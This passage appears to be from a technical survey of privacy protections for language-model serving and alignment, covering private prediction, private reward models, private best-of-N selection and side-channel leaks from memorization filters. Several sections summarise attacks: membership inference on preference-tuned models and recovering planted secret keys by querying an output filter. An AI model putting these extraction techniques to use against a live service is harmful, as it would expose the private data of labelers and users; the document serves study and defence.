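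Flemings and colleagues wanted a standard guarantee and a number of answers fixed in advance. Their system, *PMixED*, fine-tunes 80 copies of GPT-2 on separate parts of the data. For each token it includes each copy with a probability of 3%, so it uses two or three on average and about 9% of the time none. It then mixes each chosen copy's probabilities with the public model's:

mixed probability = λ · private + (1 − λ) · public

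If a private copy gives a token a probability of 90%, the public model gives it 1%, and λ is 0.1, the mixture gives it 9.9%. PMixED uses the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the public model, then averages the mixtures and samples a token from the average.

With ε = 8 and 1,024 tokens, PMixED's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 31.95, compared with 38.63 for the public model and 25.11 for unprotected fine-tuning. PMixED beat DP-SGD on both datasets tested, with perplexity about 1 point lower on Wikipedia and 3 points lower on the other. Its guarantee also covers a whole part of the data at once, whereas the DP-SGD baseline protected single examples.

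Flemings and colleagues present this as confirmation that private prediction can outperform private training at large query budgets, and cite van der Maaten and Hannun, who found the opposite. Their results fit the earlier finding better. Raising the budget to 8,192 tokens worsened PMixED's result by 1.6 points, which would put it slightly behind DP-SGD on Wikipedia text, and the DP-SGD model can answer any number of queries. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that the query budget is perhaps their method's biggest limitation.

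A host can also run private prediction once and reuse the result. In *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models*, Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025) have a model read several private records in parallel. They average the resulting token scores and blend them with scores from a public prompt to generate synthetic examples. Each generated token uses some of the privacy budget. The host can then put the finished examples into any number of later prompts without using more, because post-processing preserves differential privacy.

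### PAC privacy, a different guarantee

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) greatly increased the number of tokens by changing what the host promises. They drew 128 overlapping subsets from 2,064 records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tuned a small add-on to GPT-2 on each subset. The host picks one subset at random as the real one and keeps the choice secret.

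For each token, the public model lists 200 candidates, and all 128 adapted models vote. The host adds noise to the real model's vote, with more noise when the models disagree more, and returns the token with the highest noisy score among those that received a vote. If all the models agree, the token gives no information about which subset is real, so no noise is needed. With greedy voting, all the models agreed at 83% of positions.

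PAC privacy limits the mutual information between the secret and the released text, which is how much the text reduces uncertainty about the secret on average. If each token may reveal at most b nats, T tokens reveal at most bT. An attacker guessing whether a record is in the real subset starts at 50% and can gain at most

√(bT/2)

With b = 2^−32 and a million tokens, the gain is 0.0108, so the attacker is right at most 51.08% of the time. But the budget is finite, and at the same b the limit reaches 60% after about 86 million tokens.

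The public model predicted 38.2% of next tokens correctly, and a model fine-tuned on all the articles predicted 43.9%. The protected system predicted 42.4%, which kept 74% of the gain from fine-tuning. Most of the remaining gap came from training each model on half the records.

When the models disagreed, the noise made the choice among the tokens they had voted for almost random. This did little harm because in 70% of these cases no model had voted for the correct token, and in the rest the majority was right only about half the time. The noise would probably do more harm with a stronger model whose majority is usually right. The experiment tested only one small model on one collection of text. Running all 128 versions made generation five times slower.

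Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their method with their own version of PMixED, setting both so that an attacker could be right at most 73% of the time. Their method kept 98% of the improvement its models made without noise, at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56%, and 3% or less at a million tokens. However, they split their small collection into at most 32 parts for PMixED, which was designed for 80.

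PAC privacy also gives a weaker guarantee than differential privacy, which holds for every possible dataset, whatever the attacker already knows. PAC privacy assumes that the host chose the data at random in a known way and that the attacker does not know the choice. It also limits only the average leakage, so a rare output could reveal much more than a typical one.

Neither guarantee stops a model from repeating private text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a string and forced every model trained on a subset containing the string to output it. With b = 2^−16, the system returned the string about half the time, whether or not the real subset contained it. The attacker could not tell whether the string was in the real training data, but could still read it.

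### Reward models trained privately

The same difference matters for best-of-N. The host can use a reward model trained with differential privacy to rerank answers without limit, but if the model was trained without it, the host has to add noise to each selection and keep count of the answers.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents an alignment method that uses the entire privacy budget on the reward model, then applies best-of-N to answers from an unchanged base model. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the complete system has the same ε and δ as the reward model. The host could also distil the selected answers into new weights and publish them without further privacy loss, provided the prompts used for distillation are not protected data.

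Reward models are also easier to train privately than language models. Cho and Sun keep most of the reward model fixed and train only a final layer, which computes a weighted sum of features φ. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the gradient is

a · (φ(w) − φ(l)), with a between −1 and 0

If no feature vector is longer than L, no gradient is longer than 2L, so DP-SGD can use 2L as its limit without shortening any gradients. Direct preference optimization trains the language model itself, and its gradient contains the change in an answer's probability divided by that probability. This ratio can be arbitrarily large for unlikely answers, so DP-SGD has to shorten many gradients, which biases training.

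Noise in the language model's weights can also make it worse than the base model, whereas noise in the reward model can lead to bad choices only among answers the base model wrote.

The guarantee covers later steps only if they do not use the protected data again. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a method for medical chatbots, uses the same patient dialogues for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and reinforcement learning. It protects all three stages and adds up their privacy losses, so a total ε of 6 would leave 2 for each stage if divided equally. Similarly, a host that used protected comparisons to choose N or to calibrate LARA's harm penalty would have to add the resulting privacy loss to the total.

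Methods also differ in what they keep private. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and Wei (2026) protect only which answer a person preferred, and assume that the attacker already knows the prompt and both answers. This suits paid labelers who compare public texts. Cho and Sun also protect the prompt and answers, because users' conversations can identify them. Their example is a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease.

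If only the preference is private, a simple method is to flip each label at random with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before training. This flips 12% of labels at ε = 2 and 47.5% at ε = 0.1, which leaves little information. Labelers can do this themselves, so even the developer never sees their true choices.

That extra protection takes more data. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) proves that with 100 times as many comparisons, the error added by privacy falls about 10-fold if labelers randomise their own choices, and about 100-fold if a trusted developer adds the noise.

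Evidence on the accuracy cost for real language models is still thin:

- In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, a 2025 paper that trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on privatised labels, the aligned model's score rose from 0.53 at ε = 0.1 to 0.61 at ε = 2.
- Cho and Sun tested Gemma-2B-IT on Anthropic's public preference data, and their method did better than earlier private methods at every budget they tried.
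- Jiang and colleagues report better trade-offs than other private methods on three benchmarks and three model families.

Comparisons among private methods do not show how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing privacy. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) at least shows that a model can still learn from rewards under differential privacy. With ε = 8, private reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49.1% to 51.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 70.7% to 74.3% on GSM8K. The same training without the reward signal produced no gain. The method protects the training prompts but not people's preferences.

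A labeler may also get less protection than a reported ε suggests, because ε often applies to one comparison and a labeler may supply many. Under Ponomareva and colleagues' conversion, an ε of 2 per comparison becomes 40 for someone who contributed 20 comparisons, which is practically no guarantee. To protect labelers, a developer has to limit how many comparisons each contributes or treat all of one person's comparisons as a single record during training.

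## Private best-of-N: protecting the people whose preferences trained the reward model

In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) protect the people whose preferences trained a reward model when the model itself was not trained privately. They add noise to the model's scores before the host picks an answer, and argue that this noise also prevents reward hacking, so the method can protect privacy without reducing answer quality.

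### How selected answers can reveal a record

Suppose a labeler preferred "Ask your pharmacist" to a dosing schedule as an answer to the ibuprofen question. Without this preference in its training data, the reward model would score "Ask your pharmacist" at 1.00 and the schedule at 1.05. Including the preference raises the score for "Ask your pharmacist" to 1.10. The base model generates each answer half the time.

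With best-of-16, the pool almost always contains both answers, so the host returns the higher-scoring one more than 99.99% of the time. Adding the record therefore switches the assistant from nearly always giving the schedule to nearly always saying "Ask". An attacker who knew how the assistant would behave without the record could detect the record with a single question.

Real attacks are harder because two answers rarely score so close together, one record among tens of thousands usually changes scores very little, and the attacker has to estimate how the service would behave without that record. Jain and colleagues describe an attack that any customer could carry out. The attacker writes prompts that make both answers from a suspected record likely, sends them many times, and looks for shifts in how often each answer comes back.

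### Measured attacks on preference data

Working out whether a particular record was in a training set is called membership inference. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, measured how well it works on language models fine-tuned with preference data. Their attack compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. For each answer y it calculates

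ρ(y) = P_tuned(y) / P_reference(y)

The attack score for a comparison is ρ(preferred answer) − ρ(rejected answer). A high value suggests that the model trained on that comparison.

Feng and colleagues report the probability that a random training record gets a higher attack score than a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. They used answers from the programming site Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer had more votes, and film reviews from IMDB, where the preferred text was more positive:

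| Model and data | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Stack Exchange | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, Stack Exchange | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Reinforcement learning probably leaks less because the language model trains on its own answers, and the comparisons affect it only through the reward model's scores. On Stack Exchange, the Mistral model trained with reinforcement learning also earned a higher average reward, so it leaked less without doing worse at the task.

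The attack worked less well on IMDB because the task is easy. Mistral-7B learned to tell preferred from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy in the first fifth of a pass through the data, so it treated new reviews much like the ones it had trained on.

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found a similar pattern for near-verbatim copying. Models tuned with reinforcement learning were unlikely to memorise the reward model's training data, while training directly on preferences made memorisation more likely.

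These results are reassuring for a developer who discards the reward model after training, but less so for best-of-N, where the reward model keeps running. That model is trained directly on the comparisons, with the same loss as direct preference optimization, which in effect trains a reward model whose score is β·ln ρ(y). An attacker who could read a served reward model's scores might therefore do about as well as Feng and colleagues did. Users of best-of-N see only which answer won, which gives an attacker much less information.

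Jain and colleagues do not run a membership inference attack on a reranking service, and nobody else appears to have published one. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on steering, another serving-time method, in *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*. They found that an attacker could tell with reasonably high accuracy whether a particular example had been used to make a steering vector.

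Their remedy limits the length of each example's activation difference, averages the differences, and adds Gaussian noise once. The host can then use the noisy vector for any number of answers without further privacy loss, but if it steers several layers, the ε values of their vectors add up. Jain and colleagues overlook this method when they write that all earlier private alignment works at training time.

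### PrivBoN: noise before selection

Private Best-of-N, or PrivBoN, draws N answers, adds independent random noise to each score, and returns the answer with the highest noisy score. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution of scale σ, for which

P(noise ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t/σ))

The host sets σ = 2Δ/ε, where the sensitivity Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score.

To see why this protects privacy, take a fixed pool with scores r₁ to r_N. Answer k wins with a noisy score of t if its own noisy score is t and all the others are lower. Multiplying the density for answer k by the probabilities for the others gives

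(1/σ)·e^((r_k − t)/σ)·exp(−S·e^(−t/σ)), with S = Σ_j e^(r_j/σ)

Integrating over all values of t gives the probability that answer k wins:

P(k) = e^(r_k/σ) / S

This is soft best-of-N with σ in place of β. A host that already uses soft best-of-N therefore provides some privacy protection, and can calculate how much if it knows Δ.

Removing one person's data from the reward model's training set changes each score by at most Δ, so e^(r_k/σ) and the sum S each change by a factor of at most e^(Δ/σ). P(k) therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/σ), which equals e^ε. The pool comes from the base model and does not depend on the preference data, so the guarantee also holds for the answer the user receives.

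In the ibuprofen example, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 1 give σ = 0.2. The host now returns "Ask" about 44% of the time without the record and 56% with it, so one answer reveals little. But if an attacker asks 100 times, the expected counts are 44 and 56, and each typically varies by about 5. The attacker could often tell the two cases apart, so, as with any form of private prediction, the host has to keep count of the answers it gives.

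Jain and colleagues also analysed PrivBoN with Gaussian noise. As the pool grows, this version goes back to picking the highest-scoring answer, so it loses the protection against reward hacking that Gumbel noise provides.

### Why the same noise limits reward hacking

Best-of-N favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation E and are independent of true quality. The selected answer's error can't exceed the largest of the N errors, so the average overestimate is at most E·√(2·ln N). This limit grows slowly but without bound as N increases.

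With PrivBoN and a large pool, an answer with error x gets an extra weight of e^(x/σ). Multiplying the bell curve by this weight gives

exp(−x²/(2E²))·exp(x/σ) ∝ exp(−(x − E²/σ)²/(2E²))

This is the same bell curve, shifted up by E²/σ. With E = 0.35 and σ = 0.25, the average overestimate levels off at 0.49 as the host draws more answers. The corresponding upper bound for best-of-N is 1.43 at N = 4,096 and keeps rising with N.

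### The threshold at which privacy costs nothing

More noise reduces overrating but also makes the host ignore useful differences between scores. Jain and colleagues show that PrivBoN's regret, the loss in true quality compared with an ideal way of answering, is at most about

σ·C + E²/σ + E·√C

plus a term that disappears as N grows. C is the coverage coefficient, which is large when the base model rarely produces the ideal answers. The first term is the loss from using the scores too little, and the second is the loss from overrated answers. The third is the same, up to a constant, as the worst-case loss that Huang and colleagues proved no selection method can avoid.

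The derivative of the first two terms is C − E²/σ², which is zero at

σ* = E/√C

At this noise level, all three terms are equal and the bound is 3·E·√C. Privacy requires σ to be at least 2Δ/ε. That is no more than σ* when

ε ≥ ε* = 2Δ·√C/E

Jain and colleagues give an example with an error E of 0.35, a sensitivity of 0.1 and a coverage coefficient of 2. The best noise scale is then 0.35/1.41, or about 0.25, and the threshold is 0.2·1.41/0.35, or about 0.8. A host with a budget of at least 0.8 per answer would want that much noise even if it did not care about privacy.

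The threshold is lower for worse reward models, because their scores need more noise anyway. As a reward model approaches perfection, E approaches zero and the threshold rises without limit, so privacy always reduces quality somewhat.

"Free" also has a narrower meaning than the paper's title suggests. Jain and colleagues state that regret matches the best possible rate for every budget above the threshold, but this holds only if the host keeps the noise at σ*. With a budget of 8, privacy alone would require a noise scale of just 0.025, but at that scale the second term is 4.9, ten times its value at σ*. A host that used σ* instead would get a per-answer ε of 0.8, however large its budget.

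An upper bound on regret can match the best possible rate and still be far above the lower bound. In the example, the upper bound is 1.48 and the lower bound is 0.12. If quality runs from 0 to 1, regret can't exceed 1, so an upper bound of 1.48 is uninformative.

The formula for the threshold assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the pool is very large. For scores from 0 to 5 and σ = 1, Jain and colleagues estimate that the quality guarantee holds only above roughly 10,000 candidates. Hosts don't know C for their own prompts, so they cannot check whether their budget is above the threshold.

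### PrivITP: a noisy cut-off and a noisy search

Inference-time pessimism, a method by Huang and colleagues, accepts answers with a probability that grows linearly with their score above a cut-off λ. Private Inference-Time Pessimism (PrivITP) adds noise to this method and has separate settings for privacy and for trust in the reward model.

In phase 1, the host draws N answers, calculates λ from their scores and adds Gaussian noise to it. If every score rose by Δ, λ would rise by exactly Δ, and smaller changes move it less. One person's data can therefore change λ by at most Δ, regardless of the size of the pool. For noise with standard deviation σ_X, this phase costs

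ε₁ = Δ·√(2·ln(1.25/δ)) / σ_X

In phase 2, the host goes through a fresh set of answers in order. It adds new Gaussian noise to each score and accepts the answer with a probability proportional to how far the noisy score exceeds the noisy cut-off. It returns the first answer it accepts, or a plain sample from the base model if it accepts none.

Each rejection reveals a little about the reward model, and so does the final acceptance. If the host stops at answer number t, phase 2 costs

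ε₂ = (t − 1)·κ + κ_last

where κ and κ_last are the costs of one rejection and of the acceptance. Both fall as the noise gets stronger. This calculation covers the stopping time itself, so an attacker who estimates t from the response time gains nothing beyond what the host has already counted.

The host knows an answer's privacy loss only after producing the answer. It can deduct the actual loss from a total privacy budget and stop when the next answer might exceed what is left. In a test with up to 16 candidates and a total ε of 50, this approach allowed about three times as many answers as deducting the maximum loss every time.

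The second phase adds little computation because the host generates new answers only until it accepts one. With N = 256, PrivITP took 6% to 14% longer per request than PrivBoN.

### Accuracy with 4,096 candidates

Jain and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used the four reward models from the experiments by Huang and colleagues. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model, accuracy changed by the following percentages relative to the base model alone:

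| Test and reward model | Best-of-N | PrivBoN | PrivITP | Pessimism without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | −5.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-RM | −1.9 | +1.2 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-RM | +7.6 | +6.9 | +7.5 | +7.6 |
| GSM8K, ArmoRM | +6.5 | +5.8 | +6.6 | +6.8 |
| MMLU, OASST | +2.5 | +2.3 | +3.8 | +5.1 |
| MMLU, Gemma-RM | +5.5 | +4.2 | +6.1 | +7.4 |
| MMLU, Llama-RM | −12.7 | +1.9 | +2.8 | +4.7 |
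| MMLU, ArmoRM | +8.4 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +8.2 |
| MATH, OASST | −5.2 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| MATH, Gemma-RM | +2.1 | +2.9 | +3.4 | +3.5 |
| MATH, Llama-RM | +10.8 | +9.1 | +10.3 | +10.7 |
| MATH, ArmoRM | +6.1 | +4.5 | +7.0 | +7.8 |

Both private methods stayed above the base model in all twelve cases, while best-of-N fell below it in four. This is good evidence that softer selection prevents the worst reward hacking. But best-of-N beat PrivBoN in seven cases and both private methods in three. Many of these gaps are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 1 point on GSM8K, 1.5 to 2 on MATH and 2 to 4 on MMLU.

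The last column, pessimism without noise, is the better baseline for measuring how much privacy reduces performance, because it also prevents reward hacking. It matched or beat PrivITP in all but one case, by up to 2.6 points.

With other base models, adding privacy sometimes reduced the accuracy gains much more. On Gemma-2-2B, best-of-N with ArmoRM raised accuracy on the MMLU questions by 23.2%, compared with 1.1% for PrivBoN and 2.5% for PrivITP. Pessimism without noise raised it by 15.7%. On GSM8K with the same models, noise reduced the gain from pessimism from 23.2% to 14.2%. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that privacy can be added without losing accuracy.

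They are also surprising because Jain and colleagues chose the noise scale that gave PrivBoN the highest accuracy on held-out questions. With very little noise, PrivBoN behaves like best-of-N, so a full search should have found a setting with accuracy close to 23%. The search may not have included such small values, or the setting that did best on the held-out questions may have done poorly on the test questions.

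On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, best-of-N did not get worse with more candidates. A judge model preferred best-of-N's answers to the base model's 91% to 93% of the time. Both private methods scored lower than best-of-N in all twelve combinations of reward model and pool size, by about 1 to 4 points. Jain and colleagues conclude that the private methods do not meaningfully reduce performance because the error ranges overlap, but the consistency of the gap suggests a small, real reduction.

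### Noise levels and the number of answers

None of these accuracy results comes with a value of ε. Jain and colleagues chose the noise for accuracy and reported privacy budgets separately, for ArmoRM on GSM8K. Those budgets depend on the sensitivity Δ, which nobody had measured or proved for this reward model, so Jain and colleagues set Δ to the full range of the model's scores, about 0.39. No record can move a score further than that.

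This assumption is safe, but Δ = 0.39 is almost four times the 0.1 in their example of free privacy. With the same error and coverage, the threshold per answer rises from 0.8 to 0.78·1.41/0.35, or about 3.2. If scores and true quality lie on the same scale, the error E cannot exceed the range. Since C is never below 1, the threshold is then at least 2, even for a useless reward model.

The next table adds two calculations to the published budgets. The first is the number of answers that fit within a total ε of 50 if the host adds up the ε of each answer. The experiment on stopping times used the same total. For PrivITP, the calculation uses the published ε at the average stopping time. The second, in the last column, is how many times more likely PrivBoN is to pick a candidate with the highest possible score than one with the lowest, which is e^(0.39/σ).

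| Noise σ | ε per answer, PrivBoN | ε per answer, PrivITP | Answers, PrivBoN | Answers, PrivITP | Highest against lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.80 | 47.50 | 6 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 3.12 | 18.19 | 16 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.56 | 8.33 | 32 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.04 | 5.45 | 48 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.85 | 64 | 12 | 1.5 |

Even with the strongest noise, the host could give only 64 answers across all users for as long as it keeps the same reward model. A total ε of 50 gives almost no protection, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^50. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, deep learning practitioners accept a total of roughly 10 at most, and with that total PrivBoN could give 12 answers.

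Jain and colleagues write in their introduction that their guarantee holds "regardless of query budget". But it holds for one answer at a time, and it covers a whole service only if the host stops answering when the total privacy budget is used up.

At ε = 0.78, reranking also does little to improve the answers. Suppose half of the base model's answers are correct, and a perfect reward model gives correct answers the highest score and wrong ones the lowest. Best-of-16 would return a correct answer almost every time. With a large pool of candidates, PrivBoN would return one 60% of the time at ε = 0.78, 83% at ε = 3.12, and 98% at ε = 7.8.

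Setting the sensitivity Δ to the reward's full range limits the effect of replacing the entire preference dataset, not just one person's data. At ε = 0.78, a reward model trained on completely different judgements could change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 2.2, so the judgements can have only a small influence. In return, a labeler who supplied hundreds of comparisons gets the same protection as one who supplied a single comparison. With a smaller Δ, the host would have to make sure that Δ covers the combined effect of all of a person's comparisons.

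Jain and colleagues report that PrivITP matches or outperforms PrivBoN at the same privacy level, but their accuracy tests gave both methods the same amount of noise. The table shows that at equal noise, PrivITP uses five to six times as much ε per answer as PrivBoN. Even with σ = 1, PrivITP's ε of 3.85 is higher than PrivBoN's with σ = 0.25. A fair test would compare PrivITP at σ = 1 with PrivBoN at about σ = 0.2.

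Likewise, the threefold increase in the number of answers is relative to PrivITP itself under a looser method of counting privacy loss, and PrivBoN can still give more answers than PrivITP at the same noise level. Jain and colleagues note that their figures for PrivITP assume the worst possible scores, so tighter calculations might narrow the gap.

PrivITP's figures also use δ = 0.01, which is far too high for a dataset with thousands of records. Lowering δ to 0.00001 multiplies the phase 1 privacy loss by 1.56 and would raise the total at σ = 1 from 3.85 to about 5.2. PrivBoN does not need a δ.

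### Candidates that already carry the preferences

The privacy proof assumes that the N candidates are independent of the protected data. This assumption fails if the developer fine-tuned the base model on the same comparisons. For example, a company might use pharmacists' preferences to tune a model with direct preference optimization, then train a reward model on the same preferences to rerank the tuned model's outputs.

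Adding noise to the selection cannot fix this, because even with infinite noise PrivBoN returns a random sample from the base model, which has already learned from the records. The attack by Feng and colleagues, which reached 0.93 on a model trained this way, doesn't involve a reward model. It needs the model's probabilities, so it is easiest when the weights are public.

If the developer instead uses reinforcement learning with the same reward model, the measured leakage may be small, but the proof does not apply. It also does not apply when the host copies examples from the preference data into the system prompt.

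Jain and colleagues say that the base model may already have been through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. A host therefore has to find out which data went into that training, and someone who downloads a model often cannot. It is safest to use a base model from elsewhere and train the reward model on newly collected comparisons. If a developer must use the same comparisons for both, it can train the base model privately and add the ε from that training to the ε for the selected answers.

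### Training the reward model privately instead

Jain and colleagues compare their methods with best-of-N and with pessimism without noise, but not with best-of-N using a privately trained reward model, which Cho and Sun had published a few months earlier. The missing comparison is the one that matters for most hosts, because Cho and Sun's method also protects the labelers and allows any number of answers. It depends on the same condition about the base model.

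Cho and Sun's theory suggests that private training can be cheap. For a reward model with a fixed network and a trained final layer of d weights, they show that the loss in quality from learning with n comparisons grows roughly as

d/n + d/(n²·ε²)

The first term is the error from limited data, and the second is the error that privacy adds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second is 1/(n·ε²) times the first. With ε = 1 and the 32,000 comparisons that Cho and Sun used in their language model experiment, the added error would be tiny. However, the constants could be large, and the theory assumes that a weighted sum of the fixed network's features can capture people's preferences.

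In simulations with artificial data, the method also worked with fewer comparisons, though not in every setting. With 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for moving away from the base model, the best use of the private reward model achieved 57% of the possible improvement, while private direct preference optimization made the model much worse than no alignment. But with 100 comparisons and a weak penalty, private direct preference optimization did better than the private reward model.

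A reward model trained privately with ε = 1 can thus be used for unlimited answers, with a total ε little higher than PrivBoN uses for one answer at its strongest published setting. The comparison isn't exact, because Cho and Sun's guarantee protects a single comparison, while PrivBoN's guarantee with the full-range sensitivity protects everything a labeler contributed. For someone who supplied 20 comparisons, an ε of 1 per comparison becomes about 20, which is still less than PrivBoN would use for 26 answers at ε = 0.78 each.

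Jiang and colleagues protect only the preference labels, so their version does not hide whether a comparison was in the training data. They say they did not design it specifically to defend against membership inference.

PrivBoN remains useful for a host that has bought a reward model and cannot retrain it, especially one that needs only a few protected answers. To give more protected answers, the host would need proof that one person's data changes the scores by much less than their full range. Probably only the reward model's developer could provide that proof, and a developer with that much control over training could usually train the model privately instead.

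## GitHub Copilot's memorization filter and what it revealed

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can infringe copyright or expose personal details. In June 2022, GitHub added an optional filter that blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters if they matched public code (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022).

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) showed that a memorization filter can reveal things about the training data that the model alone would not. The paper calls any leak from the parts of a system around the model a "privacy side channel".

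### Memorization-free decoding

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) introduced a filter that runs during generation. Before emitting each token, the system checks whether it would complete a k-token sequence that occurs in the training data. If so, the system emits the most likely token that does not complete such a sequence.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant had trained on the note "Mrs Hall takes ramipril every morning", k is 5, and each word is one token. After "Mrs Hall takes ramipril", the word "every" would complete a five-token match, so the system might write "each" instead. The customer then reads "Mrs Hall takes ramipril each morning", which reveals the same fact without copying the note verbatim.

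Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every token would be far too slow, so the system uses a Bloom filter, a compact table of fingerprints. The filter flags all sequences that were added to it and occasionally flags one that wasn't. No training sequence of k tokens can appear in the output, but the serving stack now contains a searchable record of the whole training set.

### What a passed or missing text reveals

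If the filter is exact, the system cannot output any sequence of k tokens from its training data. Any k-token sequence that appears in an answer was therefore certainly not in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues call this non-membership inference.

The opposite conclusion is harder to draw, because a text can be missing from an answer for two reasons. The filter may have blocked it, or the model may never have been going to write it. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a text was in the training data, and the model without a filter would write it with probability q. If the text does not appear, the chance that it was in the data becomes

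0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5·(1 − q)) = 1 / (2 − q)

This is barely above 50% when q = 0.01 and 99% when q = 0.99. A missing text is thus strong evidence only if the model would otherwise almost certainly have written it, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that an attacker can often create that situation. If users can switch the filter off, as they could in Copilot, comparing the outputs with the filter on and off shows directly whether it intervened.

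An attacker who studies only the model has much weaker evidence, since a single passage may barely change the weights. The filter treats a passage the model has memorized the same as one that had no effect on the weights.

### Dating Copilot's training data

Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on Copilot, whose training data was already public. They sampled changes made at different times to tqdm, a popular code library. With the filter on, Copilot could produce the code from every sampled change made after October 2021, so they concluded that the training data was probably last collected that month. OpenAI models of the time, such as text-davinci-003, had the same cutoff.

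GitHub had not published the details of its filter, which seemed to use fuzzy matching. A fuzzy filter also blocks new code that resembles old code, so a block does not prove that the exact code was in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues accepted that this would cause some false positives and reported several for changes from before October 2021, but the shift at that date was still clear.

The test directly dates only the collection of code that the filter searched, which GitHub described as public code, not as the training set. The conclusion about training therefore assumes that both came from the same snapshot, which the matching OpenAI cutoff makes plausible. The test showed that the inference works on a commercial service whose filter is a black box, although the cutoff date it revealed is not very sensitive.

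### Recovering keys from a simulated filter

The same inference can recover whole texts. For this experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, and built a filter from all the 20-token sequences in its training data. They then added 1,000 private keys, long random strings that people use to log in to servers. They recovered about 900 of them:

| GPT-Neo model | Keys recovered | Average number of requests |
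|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

Model size made almost no difference because the information came from the filter. GPT-Neo had never trained on these keys, so the experiment simulated a leak from a training set and did not recover a real secret from GPT-Neo's data. It still shows that a service can leak a secret that its model does not contain.

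The attack also has practical limits. The attacker must know some text next to the secret, which is easy for keys because they start with a standard header but harder for most private documents. A host could also notice hundreds of thousands of unusual requests, unless the attacker spread them over many accounts.

### Filters that compare requests from different users

A host can compare requests from all its users to catch attackers with many accounts. Blacklight, a defence for image classifiers, stores a fingerprint of every submitted image and rejects new images that closely resemble earlier ones. It is meant to stop attackers who resubmit an image with small changes until the classifier gets it wrong.

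Debenedetti and colleagues acted as ordinary users and submitted 1,000 images, then tested whether an attacker could tell them apart from 1,000 others. The attacker used the filter's rejections to identify all 1,000 submitted images, with no false positives.

If the pharmacy's host used a filter like this for text, someone could enter a question a neighbour might have asked, and a rejection would suggest that somebody had already asked it. Neither private training nor careful data selection would help, because customers' questions were never in the training data. Keeping a separate history for each user would prevent the leak, but the filter would then miss attackers with several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a random threshold for the number of similar requests might help, but they did not test one.

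Some tools for detecting machine-written text have the same problem. They store everything a model writes and search this archive when someone submits a text, so a match can reveal that the model wrote the text for another user.

### Removing data and training privately

Differential privacy in training does not cover a filter that someone builds from the same data. Suppose the system would output a certain sentence half the time if the sentence were not in the training set. If it is in the set, the filter reduces this probability to 0. The definition would then require

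0.5 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

No value of ε satisfies this unless δ is at least 0.5, so the service as a whole has no privacy guarantee, even though the guarantee for the weights still holds.

Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, raise a similar issue because developers usually build their vocabulary from training data. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the usernames of individual Reddit users, and Debenedetti and colleagues recovered all of it by sending about 820 million requests. Recovering a vocabulary built from public data is harmless, but one built from medical records could reveal private information.

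A developer can also remove sensitive text before training so that there is nothing to filter, but deleting exact copies may not be enough. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token sequences that their models could complete word for word. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained new models from scratch, but the new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others were easy to predict, such as counting patterns. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

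Removing data can also create a side channel. Deduplication deletes repeated or very similar records, so whether one record is kept can depend on others. In an experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, the presence of a single image determined whether 256 similar images, planted by an attacker, survived deduplication. Private training then protected against a difference of one record when the real difference was 256. With a nominal ε of 1, the true privacy loss was at least 7.5, and with a nominal ε of 3 it was at least 22. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because models memorise repeated text much more easily.

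The three approaches protect against different observers:

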